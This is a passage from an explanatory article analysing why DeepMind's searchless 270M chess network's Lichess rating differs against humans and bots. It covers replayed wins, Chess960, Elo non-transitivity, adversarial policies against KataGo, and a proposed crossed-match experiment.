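### Replaying a won game

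From the sixth move on, the 270M network always plays the same move in a given position. An opponent who has beaten it once can therefore win again by repeating the same moves, if the network happens to repeat its first five.

How often a player can replay a win against the network depends on how much the network varies its early moves. If it plays its usual move 70% of the time on each of the first five turns, it will play all five usual moves in 17% of games. At 50%, that falls to 3%. A player who would normally score 3% against the network but can replay a win in 17% of games would score about 19%, equivalent to a gain of about 350 rating points in that pairing.

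A bot might exploit one of the network's blind spots by accident. If the bot also always gives the same reply in the same position, it will repeat a lucky win whenever the opening moves are the same. The network's operators could prevent this by adding a little randomness to its moves later in the game, though this would make its play slightly less accurate.

Ruoss and colleagues don't report any bot that targeted the network, and such a bot is unlikely to explain the rating of 2299. The network played only 228 games in that run, and opponents had no published description of it to work from, because the first version of the paper already included the result. People don't seem to have exploited the network through repetition either. Members of the DeepMind team said in comments on a blog post that it had lost only two of 365 games against humans, a total that includes games the paper leaves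 out.

### Unfamiliar positions

A network that learned from ordinary games may be weaker in positions unlike those it trained on. For example, the rating of DeepMind's 9M network dropped from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer Random chess (Chess960), which has 960 starting positions. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change was too large for their models to handle, although they tested only the smallest one.

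The out-of-distribution study tested a larger network. It had 270 million parameters, like DeepMind's, but was trained only to predict Stockfish's best move. In tournaments, it played 100 games against each of Stockfish's five lowest skill levels. It also played humans and bots on Lichess.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Score against weakened Stockfish | 61% | 36% |
| Place among the six players | 3rd | 5th |
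| Lichess rating | 1550 (bullet) | 1571 |
| Share of Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 |

Relative to Stockfish, the network was about 200 rating points weaker in Chess960, which changes the starting position, than in standard chess, but its Lichess ratings in the two games were almost the same. The researchers suggest that this is because Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while people rely on patterns and memorized openings that Chess960 takes away. Unfamiliar positions would then hurt a searchless network against engines but not against humans, who have the same problem.

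The Lichess results are weak evidence for this. Lichess rates the two games separately, and the network's share of human opponents was four times higher in Chess960. If bots on Lichess are underrated, playing more humans would raise the network's Chess960 rating and could hide a loss of strength.

The network can handle some unfamiliar positions. It was trained without positions that had extra promoted pieces, such as three queens, yet it still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

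Unfamiliar positions could widen the gap between the 270M network's ratings against humans and against bots only if games against bots led to positions less like those in its training data. This is possible, because the training positions came mostly from human games. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the network's forecasts with Stockfish's evaluations in both kinds of game. Larger errors against bots, at the same stage of the game and in equally sharp positions, would support it.

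### When a single rating fails

A style effect is a form of non-transitivity, in which the results between several players don't fit any single scale. Elo's formula can be turned round to convert a score p into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For any three players A, B and C, a single scale requires that

D(A, B) + D(B, C) + D(C, A) = 0

Suppose A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 76% against A. Each score corresponds to a rating lead of 200 points, so the three leads add up to 600, whereas the differences between any three fixed ratings would add up to zero. If all three pairs play equally often, the best-fitting ratings are equal, and they wrongly predict a score of 50% for every pair.

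Elo ratings can also fail without a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players whose results give a clear ranking that Elo gets wrong. For example, suppose Dora scores 55% against both Emil and Finn, while Emil scores 95% against Finn. Dora beats both, but Emil has the higher total score because he beats Finn so heavily. The best-fitting Elo ratings put Emil 77 points above Dora and predict that he will score 61% against her, although he actually scores 45%.

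When results don't fit a single scale, a player's rating depends on its opponents. Suppose a human and a bot are both correctly rated 2400 and score 50% against each other. Also suppose a searchless network scores 76% against the human and 24% against the bot. If the human's and bot's ratings stay fixed, the network's rating will settle at a level that depends on how often it plays each.

| Share of games against the human | Network's rating |
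|---|---|
| 100% | 2600 |
| 50% | 2400 |
| 4.5% | about 2220 |
| 0% | 2200 |

The network's ratings against the human and against the bot differ by 400 points, although the two opponents' ratings are on the same scale. Playing more games doesn't remove the difference, because Elo ratings can depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if the schedule stays fixed and connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected Elo change is zero. It also proves that at least two schedules lead to different final ratings if the players' true advantages aren't additive, meaning that A's advantage over C doesn't always equal A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C.

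For style to explain the whole 596-point gap, the network would have to score about 85% against humans and 15% against bots exactly as strong as those humans. Studies of human chess would lead us to expect a much smaller effect.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, sampled games from a collection of over a billion played online. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and counted cycles, in which band A beats band B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and became rarer above that range.

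Their count doesn't measure the strength of the cycles, because a band counts as beating another whether it scores 51% or 80%. The decline at high ratings may be partly artificial. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used the score that Elo's formula predicts, and such scores can't form a cycle by themselves. Averaging many players in each band would also hide most differences in individual style.

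Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players in 4.7 million Lichess games where one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. They fitted a model that gives each player two numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. When they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other, the main pattern was fully transitive. Weaker cycles could still exist, and players who meet that often may not be typical.

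Large style effects therefore seem rare among strong human players. But neither study compared humans with programs as separate groups, and a searchless network differs from both people and search engines more than most people differ from one another.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The largest documented cycle of this kind comes from Go. KataGo is a Go program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

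The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's network misjudges the danger, and for most of the game the program usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move (walks through the tree) | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
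| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. By Elo's formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 points. A blind spot can therefore distort results by more than the gap between the 270M network's two ratings. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won some games against an amount of search that would take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

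People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and then won, without help from a computer, over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version that used only a small search. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when that version used 4,096 walks per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

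*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three stronger defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, says in *Adversarial policies in Go* that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. But an opponent can look for another attack, although the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, says that this took more computing power than attacking an undefended KataGo.

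The KataGo results show how much damage deliberate exploitation can do, but they also suggest that accidental exploitation on Lichess is less likely. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary could consult KataGo's network throughout. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many people had used KataGo since 2019. The bots that played DeepMind's network would have had to find a comparable weakness by chance in 228 games. They could still have taken advantage of its ordinary tactical mistakes without knowing anything about the network.

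Because DeepMind's network is public, researchers could train a similar adversary against it. If that adversary often beat the network but lost to club players, this would show that the network has a weakness of this kind, but not that any Lichess bot had exploited it.

### Crossed matches

A style effect and a mismatch between rating scales produce the same gap on Lichess, but direct matches between all three kinds of player can separate them. The experimenter would first limit a search engine until it scores 50% against a group of strong human volunteers. The 270M network would then play both the humans and the engine. The size of the style effect is

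D(network, humans) + D(humans, engine) + D(engine, network)

This sum must be zero if one scale fits all players. The middle term is already zero because the humans and the engine are equally strong, so the sum depends only on the network's two scores.

| Network's score against humans | Network's score against the engine | Style effect (points) | Left for a shift in scale (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
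| 76% | 76% | 0 | 596 |
| 76% | 50% | 200 | 396 |
| 85% | 15% | about 600 | about 0 |

The calculation uses no Lichess ratings, so it doesn't matter whether the site underrates bots. The last column assumes that the style effect would be the same size against the site's humans and bots and that nothing else contributed to the gap.

The experiment would need fewer games against people than a new Lichess rating would. The programs can play each other thousands of times, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two matches involving people. With 200 games in each of these matches and scores near 50%, the margin of error would be about 70 points. The main difficulty is finding enough volunteers strong enough to make the games close. The 9M network would make this easier, but its weaknesses may differ from those of the larger network.

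The volunteers shouldn't know which program they are playing, and both programs should take the same time per move and examine a fixed number of positions. Otherwise the result could reflect the volunteers' expectations or their use of the clock. For the same reason, everyone should play to the end, with no resignations and no help from Stockfish in won positions.

One engine isn't enough, because it may have an unusual style. The experimenter should repeat the matches with an alpha-beta engine, a tree-search engine and a searchless Leela network, each adjusted to the volunteers' level. If the network does badly against both engines that search but not against searchless Leela, search is probably the reason.

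The starting positions could then help identify the cause. If the effect shrinks in closed positions, short tactics are probably responsible. If it grows in Chess960, unfamiliar positions are a better explanation, provided the experimenter first readjusts the engines to match the humans' strength at Chess960.
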